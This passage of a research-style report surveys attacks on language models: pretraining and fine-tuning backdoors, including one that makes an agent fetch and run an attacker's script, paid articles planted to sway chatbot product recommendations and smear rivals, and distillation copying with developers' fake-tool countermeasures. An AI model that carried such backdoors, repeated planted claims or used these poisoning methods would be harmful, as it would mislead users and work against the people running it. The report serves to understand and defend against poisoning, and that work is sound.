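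They checked the result on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. They fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

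Training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps gradually made the language-switch backdoor less reliable. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the study compared only three mixtures and did not derive a rule from them. It also did not test whether any of its pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

The estimate of 190,000 pages therefore combines results from two experiments that used very different text. HalfLife tracked fluent comments of about 37 words. Souly and colleagues used documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and were full of random characters. A comment full of random characters is more likely to fail a filter, and some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which removes gibberish almost completely. A fluent comment would get through more often, but nobody has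 shown that 250 of them are enough to have any effect on a model.

### Backdoors that survive post-training

Customers use models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage does not harm them. Souly and colleagues described earlier findings on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues had found that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish survived when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, but their larger models had trained on unusually little text for their size.

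Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an AI assistant download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

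They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, which could turn up on the company's own machines without the attacker doing anything.

Hu and colleagues gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. This measure favours the attacker, but a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times.

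| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

This backdoor seldom worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The success rate jumped once fine-tuning had taught the model that format, and changed little in the later stages of post-training. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor.

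The style of the planted text mattered a great deal. Hu and colleagues compared mock conversations, in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, with ordinary technical documents that state the connection as a fact. With the company-name trigger, the documents achieved the 92.7% in the table and the conversations only 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but do nothing to correct a false fact. This makes defence harder, because ordinary prose is much harder to filter out than text laid out as a chat.

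A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents in this experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on the largest model, but only with the rare string and with one training run at each rate. The success rate fell from 20% at the 0.1% poison rate to 0.8% at a tenth of that rate, and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The small rise at the end is probably noise. A few thousand documents can therefore have a lasting effect, but an attack of that size is far from reliable.

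The experiment can't show whether what survives depends on the number of documents or their share of the training data. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so reducing the number always reduced the share too. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the test with the same 2,500 documents in a much larger training set.

### Brand preferences that mostly do not

Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences that needed no trigger. They wrote claims favouring one brand in each of three pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They then gave the models new questions and checked which answer each model assigned a higher probability, one praising the favoured brand or the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model chose the favoured brand a little over half the time.

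The table shows how many percentage points the planted claims added at a poison rate of 0.1%. Some claims were formatted as chats between a user and an assistant, and others as plain text without labels.

| Weights | Chat, after pretraining | Chat, after post-training | Plain text, after pretraining | Plain text, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
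| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

After pretraining, the preference was just as strong in large models as in small ones, but post-training removed more of it from the larger ones. In the largest model, plain text, the most natural format, left no measurable preference. The chat format left 2.6 points, which could be noise because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of brands.

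Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the poison. The trigger may explain the difference. Clean post-training contains nothing related to a secret trigger, but it directly changes ordinary answers, which a preference between brands affects.

The variety of the planted text may also explain the difference. Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of technical topics in dozens of styles. Graf and colleagues used 40 questions and answers per experiment, and at the highest rate each would have appeared roughly 26,000 times in the largest model's training data. A model could memorise them without learning a general preference. The effect of a campaign with thousands of different reviews might last longer, and Zhang and colleagues did find traces of a planted product preference after post-training in some of their models. So this result doesn't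 show that brand poisoning is harmless, but it does suggest that an assistant's sudden preference for one brand is more likely to come from the pages it retrieves than from its training data.

### Counting documents or measuring shares

HalfLife's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many comments an attacker would need to post to match each of these experiments. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. The largest model in the brand experiment trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% of its training text would be about a million comments.

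| Effect | Planted items in the training set | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, before post-training | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Agent backdoor with a rare string, 1.4% success | 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| Agent backdoor, 10.5% or 92.7% success depending on the trigger | 500,000 | 380 million | 13 million |
| Brand preference, 19 points before post-training and 2.6 after | 1 million | 800 million | 26 million |

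These figures assume that every kind of text passes the filters as often as the comments in HalfLife did, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A small company with a spam tool could manage the first two rows, but not the last. The 104 Common Crawl snapshots used for Olmo 3 averaged 2.4 billion pages each. If 3.4% of those pages had comments, reaching the last row's 26 million would mean posting on about a third of the pages with comments in an average snapshot.

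The gap widens for bigger models if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. Reaching 0.1% of a 5-trillion-token training set would take 100 million planted comments, and the attacker would have to post 2.5 billion, about 30 times the number of pages with comments in an average snapshot. If success depends on the number of poisoned comments instead, a bigger model is no harder to poison than a small one. It is therefore useful to distinguish the share from the number when someone quotes a poison rate.

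A share of documents is also different from a share of text. Graf and colleagues calculated that comments could reach 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, while the brand experiment used a rate of 0.1% measured in tokens. Because a comment is usually a small part of its page, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up much less than 0.1% of the text.

An attacker that owns websites avoids some of these limits because it can fill whole pages instead of relying on comments. Its pages still have to be crawled and pass the filters, and HalfLife's figures for comments don't measure how often that would happen.

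### General loss of quality

The evidence so far concerns planting particular behaviours in a model. A rival might instead want to make the model worse in general, and the share of bad text in the training data seems to matter much more for that.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained small language models on up to 10 billion tokens and corrupted between 0% and 50% of the samples. In each corrupted sample, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. They fitted the results to a standard formula for a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token, with an added term for quality:

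L = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/(D<sup>β</sup>Q<sup>γ</sup>) + E

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, Q is the share of samples left clean, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training set were. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. For ordinary text, β and γ were both about 0.40, so D and Q have almost the same effect. Corrupting a tenth of the samples did about as much harm as deleting them.

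Planting random junk achieves little for an attacker. It wastes the rival's computing power but hardly misleads the model, so an attacker who managed to fill 1% of a training set with junk would deprive the rival of about 1% of its data. Developers already discard far more than that in filtering. Carefully chosen wrong answers could do more harm per document because they push the model in a consistent direction.

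Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, are less reassuring about small shares. They trained models of up to 774 million weights on poisoned and clean text and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poison rate, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>

The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. In the simplest theory it is 2, because the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the error. Poison moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold.

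The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they proved that a smooth valley can't generally produce such exponents. Their proposed explanation is that much of the useful information in language lies in rare, extreme examples. A learner that ignores extremes loses that information, while one that takes them seriously also gives more influence to poison. They worked this out exactly in a simplified model, where the exponent depends on t, a number that is larger when extremes are rarer:

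- a = t/(t + 2) when the data is limited relative to the size of the model
- a = 2 − 2/t when there is plenty of data

With t = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage by a factor of only 4 or 21. The last traces of poison would therefore do more harm than the simple theory predicts. The link between this simplified model and real language models is still a hypothesis. The experiments also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and sensitivity to poison changed with model size and training length.

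For code, the best recent evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes how programmers can protect their code from unauthorised training by inserting fragments that don't change what a program does but affect what a model learns. The test used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small coding model, and varied the altered share of the fine-tuning data from 1% to 100%. The model became clearly worse at writing code when the share reached 10%, and worse still at 50%.

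A developer who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples from one supplier could plausibly face a share of 10%. A rival who floods programming forums with wrong answers would struggle to reach that share, because a pretraining set also contains code from many other sites. In the payoff test's worked example, such a rival had a one-in-five chance of spoiling a coding assistant. These experiments suggest that figure was too high for an attack on general ability.

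### Falsehoods on a single topic

Medical falsehoods fall between a backdoor and a general loss of quality, because they need no trigger but affect only one subject. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the data with misinformation, or adding that much, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them. The models' scores on standard tests didn't change.

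A share that small would barely affect the model's general quality. But the effect of poisoned text probably depends on its share of the text on the same subject. If medicine made up 1% of a dataset, poisoned medical text amounting to 0.001% of the whole would be 0.1% of the medical text. For a rare disease or a little-known product, it could be most of the relevant text. A defender should therefore estimate the poison rate for each sensitive topic as well as for the whole dataset.

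In fine-tuning, adding clean data can also increase the harm from poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples taught a model to adopt a particular persona when the name Michael appeared. Adding clean examples to 600 poisoned ones made the persona appear more often, and extra training time alone didn't explain the increase. One model showed the persona 77.3% of the time with 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, but only 7.7% of the time with 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples and the same amount of training.

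In datasets with a fixed total of 5,000 examples, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poisoned data. It also depended on the kind of clean data, and the persona almost never appeared when that data consisted of general instructions. Someone who suspects a fine-tuning dataset therefore can't rely on adding clean text to make it safe. They would have to train on the mixture and test the result.

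### Models of frontier size

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that planted web text did lasting damage to a model as large as those the leading companies sell. Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights, but without the post-training that would show whether the damage lasts. Zhang and colleagues included post-training but stopped at 7 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues also poisoned a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they did so by uploading their own fine-tuning data through OpenAI's service. Someone who can only post comments on websites can't do this to other people's copies of the model.

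Results from small models conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors became more effective as models grew, with no sign of levelling off, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that planted brand preferences nearly vanished as models grew, though their largest model was smaller than Hu and colleagues' largest. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning.

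A developer with a frontier model could find out by planting a harmless trigger in its own pretraining data and testing for it after each training stage. Adding the 250 documents would cost almost nothing, since the developer is paying for the training run anyway. The developer would have to keep the result out of its products, or choose a trigger that does no harm if found.

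## Recognising false content planted about products and rivals

An assistant's sudden preference for one brand most likely comes from pages it found while searching. Sellers pay agencies to write such pages, a service the agencies call generative engine optimisation (GEO). Some agencies also offer to damage a client's competitors.

### Why planted articles work through search

A new model takes months to train and release, but a search can pick up a page within hours. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues paid a Chinese agency $14 to promote an imaging technique that didn't exist. They supplied invented terms and figures so that they could recognise the text later. Within 28 minutes of payment, the agency had published 13 posts on five public platforms. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details.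 This single purchase shows that the method can work, but not how often.

The agency needed access only to sites that Doubao often cites, not to Doubao itself. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten assistants and found that each relied heavily on a few sources. The 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of an assistant's citations. Many of these sites let anyone publish. Of 22 publishing platforms the team tested, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. Some cited sites also belong to the company that runs the assistant. Baidu's assistant Wenxin took a fifth of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform.

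Choosing the right site mattered more than posting a lot. Researchers wrote five matched pairs of articles about obscure places and put one from each pair on a frequently cited platform and the other on a rarely cited one. The article on the frequently cited platform always showed up first. On the rarely cited sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

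Deleting a planted page doesn't remove it from answers immediately. After the team took down all the articles from another of its experiments, Doubao kept citing some of them for at least four days.

### How one author comes to look like many

When a user asks an AI assistant for the best liver tablet, it may retrieve several pages that all praise the same brand. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology compares this to giving the model a doctored reference room. If many apparent sources repeat a claim in a tidy format, the model is likely to present it as a consensus.

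Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose an honest reviewer is twice as likely to praise a good product as a bad one. Eleven independent favourable reviews would multiply the odds that the product is good by 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048. The same eleven reviews would leave the odds unchanged if the seller wrote them all and would have done so whatever the product's quality.

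Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped one network that produces such articles. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese agency and noted which accounts published them. They then found more accounts by searching for the names of those accounts' other clients. The 1,985 accounts they analysed, on three Chinese platforms, had published 466,357 articles that the team classified as paid promotion. On the video site Bilibili, which also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers, so the articles evidently weren't meant for followers.

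Over about two years, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles ranked it as the "king" above four "queens". Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin three times to rank road-bike brands, and it repeated this hierarchy twice. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

The team also asked nine assistants about nine product categories that the network's clients were targeting. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if it includes copies on other sites and every page that mentioned the client, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a separate set of 14 questions, eight assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in 68%.

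These figures don't show that the articles caused the recommendations, because some clients also have a real reputation. Clients that published more also weren't named more often, so an agency's report that it has placed 500 articles is weak evidence that they worked.

The same articles stay online, so crawlers could later collect them for training data. Removing near-copies should catch many of them. The network's most common title template, for a list of the ten best anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times. For a little-known brand, though, the remaining articles could still make up most of the text about it.

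### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026, Consumer Rights Day, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual evening programme on business misconduct to show how to make chatbots recommend a product that didn't exist. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries the full account from CCTV's finance channel.

An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System from an online shop, then invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten articles about the wristband, including made-up customer feedback and a score that ranked the wristband first in its industry. It published two of the articles through accounts the insider had prepared.

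Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts. Its source was one of the articles published that morning.

Over three days, the insider used the program to publish 11 more articles: eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. The insider said there had to be many articles, written from different angles, so that AI models could cross-check them. When the insider then asked chatbots to recommend a smart health wristband, without naming one, two recommended the Apollo-9 and ranked it near the top.

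Some reports overstate how quickly the planted articles worked. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, wrote that two models were recommending the wristband within hours of more than a dozen articles being uploaded. According to CCTV, only one chatbot responded within hours, and the question had named the product. That was an easy test because there were no genuine pages about the Apollo-9. The general request for a wristband was harder because the planted articles had to compete with pages about real products.

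CCTV didn't name the chatbots or say how many others the insider had tried, so the demonstration gives no success rate. China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese media, notes that the insider staged it for CCTV's reporters during a wider official campaign against "AI poisoning", so CCTV had a reason to look for a dramatic example. But Liu and colleagues got a similar result from their own purchase, which makes the demonstration more believable.

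According to Cheng, ByteDance said such systems had not affected Doubao. Alibaba said they had not affected the core reasoning ability of its model, Qwen. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had found the articles in a search and recommended the wristband.

The blogger aritang reports that chatbots now identify the Apollo-9 as a fake and attributes this to the news coverage that followed the programme. The chatbots had not become better at spotting planted articles. The day after the broadcast, a Bilibili user reportedly fooled them again with a different invented product.

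### The offer to smear competitors

In the same programme, the operator of the Liqing system, whom CCTV identified only as Li of Lisi Culture Media, told a reporter that businesses also use GEO against each other. According to the transcript on Huanqiu, Li said that businesses all want others to stop poisoning while they do it themselves, or give others "a little poison". Li added that a company that can't improve its own ranking can still poison a competitor it resents. When the reporter asked whether this meant smearing the competitor, Li agreed and said it was possible.

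Li gave the example of phone makers. A chatbot's answer has room for five or ten brands, and each maker may spend 100 million yuan a year on advertising. A maker left out of the answer could instead spend a few million on poisoning. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, from CCTV's news service, also reports Li's remarks about poisoning competitors.

The statement is therefore well sourced, but Li sells the service and so had a reason to exaggerate. Li didn't name any company that paid for a smear, or any victim. Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own report on the trade says that clients use GEO both to suppress negative coverage and to plant damaging information about competitors, but it gives no named case either. The evidence shows that agencies offer smears, but not how many they carry out.

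### Prices and market size

Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one agency charged 3,600 yuan a quarter for each keyword and promised that the client would appear in several models' recommendations within seven working days. Other prices vary widely with the service.

| Service | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The Liqing program | 39.9 yuan (about $5) | aritang |
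| Posts aimed at one AI platform | $14 | Liu and colleagues |
| One keyword for three months | 3,600 yuan ($522) | Lv |
| Three-month GEO subscription | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) | China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone |
| Shaping AI answers about a listed company's earnings, per quarter | About 50,000 yuan ($7,000) | Caixin Global |

These prices are small compared with what a seller might gain. In the earlier payoff example, planting false reports about a rival's boots was worth $200,000 to the boot maker, while the most expensive service in the table costs $28,000 a year. The chance of success and the penalty for getting caught therefore matter much more to a seller than the cost of the articles.

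Estimates of the size of the whole market differ too much to be useful. The Chinese research firm iiMedia, cited by Lv, put it at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in China and $11.3 billion worldwide in 2025. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, cites a South China Morning Post figure of 250 million yuan ($36 million) for the same year, about 1/140 of iiMedia's figure for China. According to Caixin Global, Global Info Research expects the market to grow by 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031. That implies less than $2 billion in 2026, while iiMedia forecasts $29.2 billion for that year.

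The firms are probably counting different things. None of the reported figures separates false content from honest marketing, so they don't measure how much poisoning is going on.

### Testing a smear

Sissons's *Negative GEO experiment* describes a test by the marketing agency Reboot Online. The agency invented a person called Fred Brazeal and checked that neither Google nor the main AI models had any information about him. It shortlisted ten established websites and published false biographical articles on a few of them. The articles accused Brazeal of unethical marketing and mentioned legal action and whistleblowers. The agency then asked 11 models the same questions several times a day for months.

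After several weeks, Perplexity and ChatGPT began to cite the articles. Perplexity consistently included the accusations when describing Brazeal, though with phrases such as "is reported as". ChatGPT's answers also mentioned them, but questioned the sources and noted that no mainstream outlet supported the claims. The other nine models never mentioned Brazeal or the articles.

Reboot Online sells GEO services, including one that helps brands get the kind of authoritative coverage Sissons recommends. The agency therefore benefits if readers conclude that smears are possible and that good publicity protects against them. Sissons doesn't say how many articles the agency published or what share of answers repeated their claims.

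The test is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a real company, because Brazeal had no genuine coverage to contradict the accusations and an established brand would have plenty. But people ask about real brands in ways that invite criticism. In its *GEO Experiment*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that an AI model, when asked about the agency's weaknesses, said it had a high turnover of account managers. The claim came from what the agency called its one bad review in 24 years. Nobody is known to have planted that review, but the case suggests that a few negative pages can be enough to shape the answer when someone asks about a company's faults.

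Assistants can also report genuine criticism despite a campaign to hide it. Tang and colleagues asked assistants whether a stock-advice company in the network was reliable. The network had published articles defending the company, but in 19 of the 25 answers the assistants mentioned that a regulator had penalised the company.

### What laboratory studies measure

For planted text to change an answer, the assistant has to retrieve it and then act on it:

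P(answer changes) = P(page is retrieved) × P(answer changes if the page is retrieved)

Most laboratory studies measure only how a manipulated page affects the model's answer once the model has the page, because the researchers supply it. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tested 1,152 product texts written to persuade a model to rank an item higher. The item reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the manipulation. If a search retrieved such a page only one time in five, the page would put the item in the top three in at most about 11% of answers.

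*SafeGEO* (2026) tested manipulation on 600 recommendation tasks. The most effective method increased how often the target appeared in the top three by 83.2 percentage points. Manipulated pages also led models to recommend products that broke the user's explicit requirements. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which Nestaas and colleagues used text to raise a fictitious camera's recommendation rate on commercial systems from 34.0% to 59.4%. According to the survey, another study with high success rates gave the model a fixed list of ten products, so it didn't test whether a search would find the manipulated one.

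Tests on the open web include retrieval, and their results vary more. Liu and colleagues published articles about an invented product on nine platforms, but only three of the ten assistants cited them within a week. After an assistant first cited the articles, an average of 4.7% of its answers contained the product's distinctive claims. The team then published three posts on each of ten other invented topics, including products, places and food. Across all topics in this second test, 28.8% of answers contained the planted details, though one topic produced none. Results differ so much between topics that it is risky to predict a campaign's success from one test.

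Sellers can manipulate pictures too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a test in which researchers subtly altered a photo of a candy watch so that an AI model would process it much like a photo of an Apple Watch. When they put the photo among Amazon search results for smart watches, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors. The researchers report that the same technique can sabotage a competitor's product.

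Detection has also worked well in the laboratory. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), an AI judge could tell clean text from the output of every manipulation method that had a meaningful effect. But these methods optimise text to influence a model, whereas the articles that Tang and colleagues collected read like ordinary product reviews. A developer that tests its detector only on laboratory examples could overestimate how well it will detect paid articles.

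### Where honest GEO ends

*What Gets Cited* (2026) advises brands practising honest GEO to state prices and specifications clearly, keep dates current and support their claims with evidence. It also recommends helping outside reviewers test the product independently, whereas a deceptive brand would write the reviews itself and sign them with invented names.

The main defence of GEO is that it helps small companies. Wang Dingtao, of a digital-culture industry association in Beijing, told Beijing Youth Daily that lesser-known brands can't afford advertising on the big platforms and that AI models are unlikely to pick them up on their own. Chen and Zhu (2026), who study competition law at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that publishing true, checkable information to win AI recommendations is normal competition, even if a company repeats it often. They would judge content by whether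 it is true, whether readers can tell that it is advertising, and whether it misleads them. True statements can still mislead if a company repeats only the flattering ones.

CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a mathematical model by Liao, Ke and Xu in which companies secretly create favourable content and some consumers detect it. In the model, such content can help people discover good products that have few genuine reviews, but it harms consumers when the worst products on the market are very bad. Any company caught using it looks worse, whatever the quality of its product. This is a defence of some covert promotion, but not of false claims or smears.

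The small-company argument explains why a brand needs to be visible, but not why it should hide who wrote its reviews. Jungco quotes Qian Wenying of the China Europe International Business School, who called the abuses "a common problem in the early stages of an industry". More than ten firms have signed a convention promising not to manipulate AI results, but promises alone haven't ended the trade. Tang and colleagues found that the number of accounts publishing paid articles each month didn't fall after the broadcast. Regulators have since begun their own campaign.

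### Signs of planted content

Anyone checking a suspicious recommendation should open the pages the assistant cites and look for the signs below, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Apollo-9 | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden cluster of near-identical reviews | Yes: 11 articles in three days, all from one program | Reviewers publish on launch day and use the same press release |
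| Experts whom nobody can trace | Yes: eight "expert" reviews by people who didn't exist | A reviewer uses a pen name |
| Claims found only on low-trust sites where anyone can post | Yes: the first articles were on the insider's own accounts | A small brand has no press coverage yet |
| Accounts with few readers that promote many unrelated products | Unknown: CCTV gave no details of the accounts' history | A freelance writer covers several industries |
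| No trace of the product outside its reviews | Yes: it had no manufacturer, shop or customers | The product isn't on sale yet |
| Claims that no test could support | Yes: "quantum entanglement sensing" | An honest company has a careless copywriter |

The Apollo-9 wristband shows five of the six signs. One author wrote all 13 articles, so treating them as a single source would have left no independent evidence that the wristband existed.

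In a smear the product is real, so the fifth row should instead cover whether the alleged fault appears anywhere else, such as in recall notices, repair forums or complaints with dates and order numbers. Several posts that make the same accusation and then recommend the same alternative brand are also worth investigating.

These signs are better for choosing what to investigate than for proving guilt. Tang and colleagues counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. In a hand-checked sample, this rule correctly flagged 60 of 65 network accounts but wrongly flagged five of seven ordinary ones. If half the accounts were ordinary, only about 56% of those flagged would belong to the network. This estimate is very rough because the sample included only seven ordinary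 accounts.

Agencies also adapt. After the broadcast, the share of the network's Bilibili articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. In early September, the bicycle brand's campaign switched mostly to other formats, chiefly articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. The brand sells real bicycles, so checking for impossible claims or a missing manufacturer would not detect the campaign.

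The timing of the articles is harder to disguise. For the typical little-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when one account promoted it, another account did too, compared with 29.4% expected by chance. About half of the Bilibili articles that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title did so within an hour. An assistant's operator can check for both patterns using only titles, account names and publication times.

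## Judging altered answers served to rivals who copy a model

A rival that copies a developer's model requests the data directly from the developer, who can therefore alter only the answers sent to that rival's accounts. Paid articles are much less selective, because they can mislead any assistant that searches the sites that carry them. This is why altered answers did better than the open web in the payoff test.

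### Copying a model through its public service

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. To copy a rival's model, a company opens accounts on the rival's public service, sends it a great many questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to predict those answers word by word, much as pretraining teaches a model to predict web text.

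Copiers particularly want the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. A student model trained on every step of a maths solution can imitate the method, but it learns little about solving the next problem if it is trained only on the final answer, such as "17".

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Chinese developers copied the company's model Claude, which it doesn't sell in China, by going through resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A typical prompt asked for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks harmless by itself. The copying became visible only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

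The AI newsletter Interconnects estimated that two of these campaigns would have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The Olmo 3 team used a dataset of about 20 billion tokens for the same kind of training. Interconnects cautions that quantity is a crude measure of what a copier gains.

Quantity matters for poisoning, however. Someone who posts comments on websites would struggle to reach 0.1% of a model's training text, but a teacher that altered every answer it sent to a copier could supply most of a post-training dataset. That is far above the 10% share at which altered code clearly harmed a small coding model. A few of the altered answers could still return to the developer if the copier or its customers post them online and the developer's crawler collects them.

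### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of carrying out the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence included network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which it traced to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

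OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the White House followed in April. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that these six companies made unauthorised copying the core of their development, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

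At least one of the agencies' claims can't be right as written. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek copied several American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another campaign, which began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

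None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted similar allegations in 2025, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The Chinese government replied in July by accusing American companies of training on Chinese models. Outsiders can't settle these disputes, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' records.

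### Fake tools in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public package. Programmers who read the code found a setting called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When it is on, Claude Code adds a request for "fake_tools" to the messages it sends to Anthropic's server. According to those programmers, the server then adds definitions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions.

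A tool definition describes something the model can use, such as a file search, and how to call it. A student model trained on conversations that involve fake tools might learn to call tools that don't exist, or waste training on them.

The setting's name makes clear that Anthropic's engineers had built a way to mislead anyone who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train a competing model. The setting depended on a switch that Anthropic controlled remotely, and it applied only to people who ran Claude Code from the command line and connected directly to Anthropic. Readers of the code can't tell whether the switch was on, or for how many users.

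The leak also covered only the program on the user's computer, so it can't show how the server handled the request, what the fake tools looked like, or whether any copier recorded them. It's also unclear how a copier could have recorded them, because if the server adds them after the request leaves the user's machine, they would appear only in the model's answers, such as when the model tried to call one.

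Programmers who studied the code thought a determined copier could easily avoid the fake tools, because the copier's own machine requested them. The leak is good evidence that Anthropic prepared to contaminate copiers' data, but it only weakly suggests that Anthropic did so.

### Secretly weakened answers in Claude Fable 5

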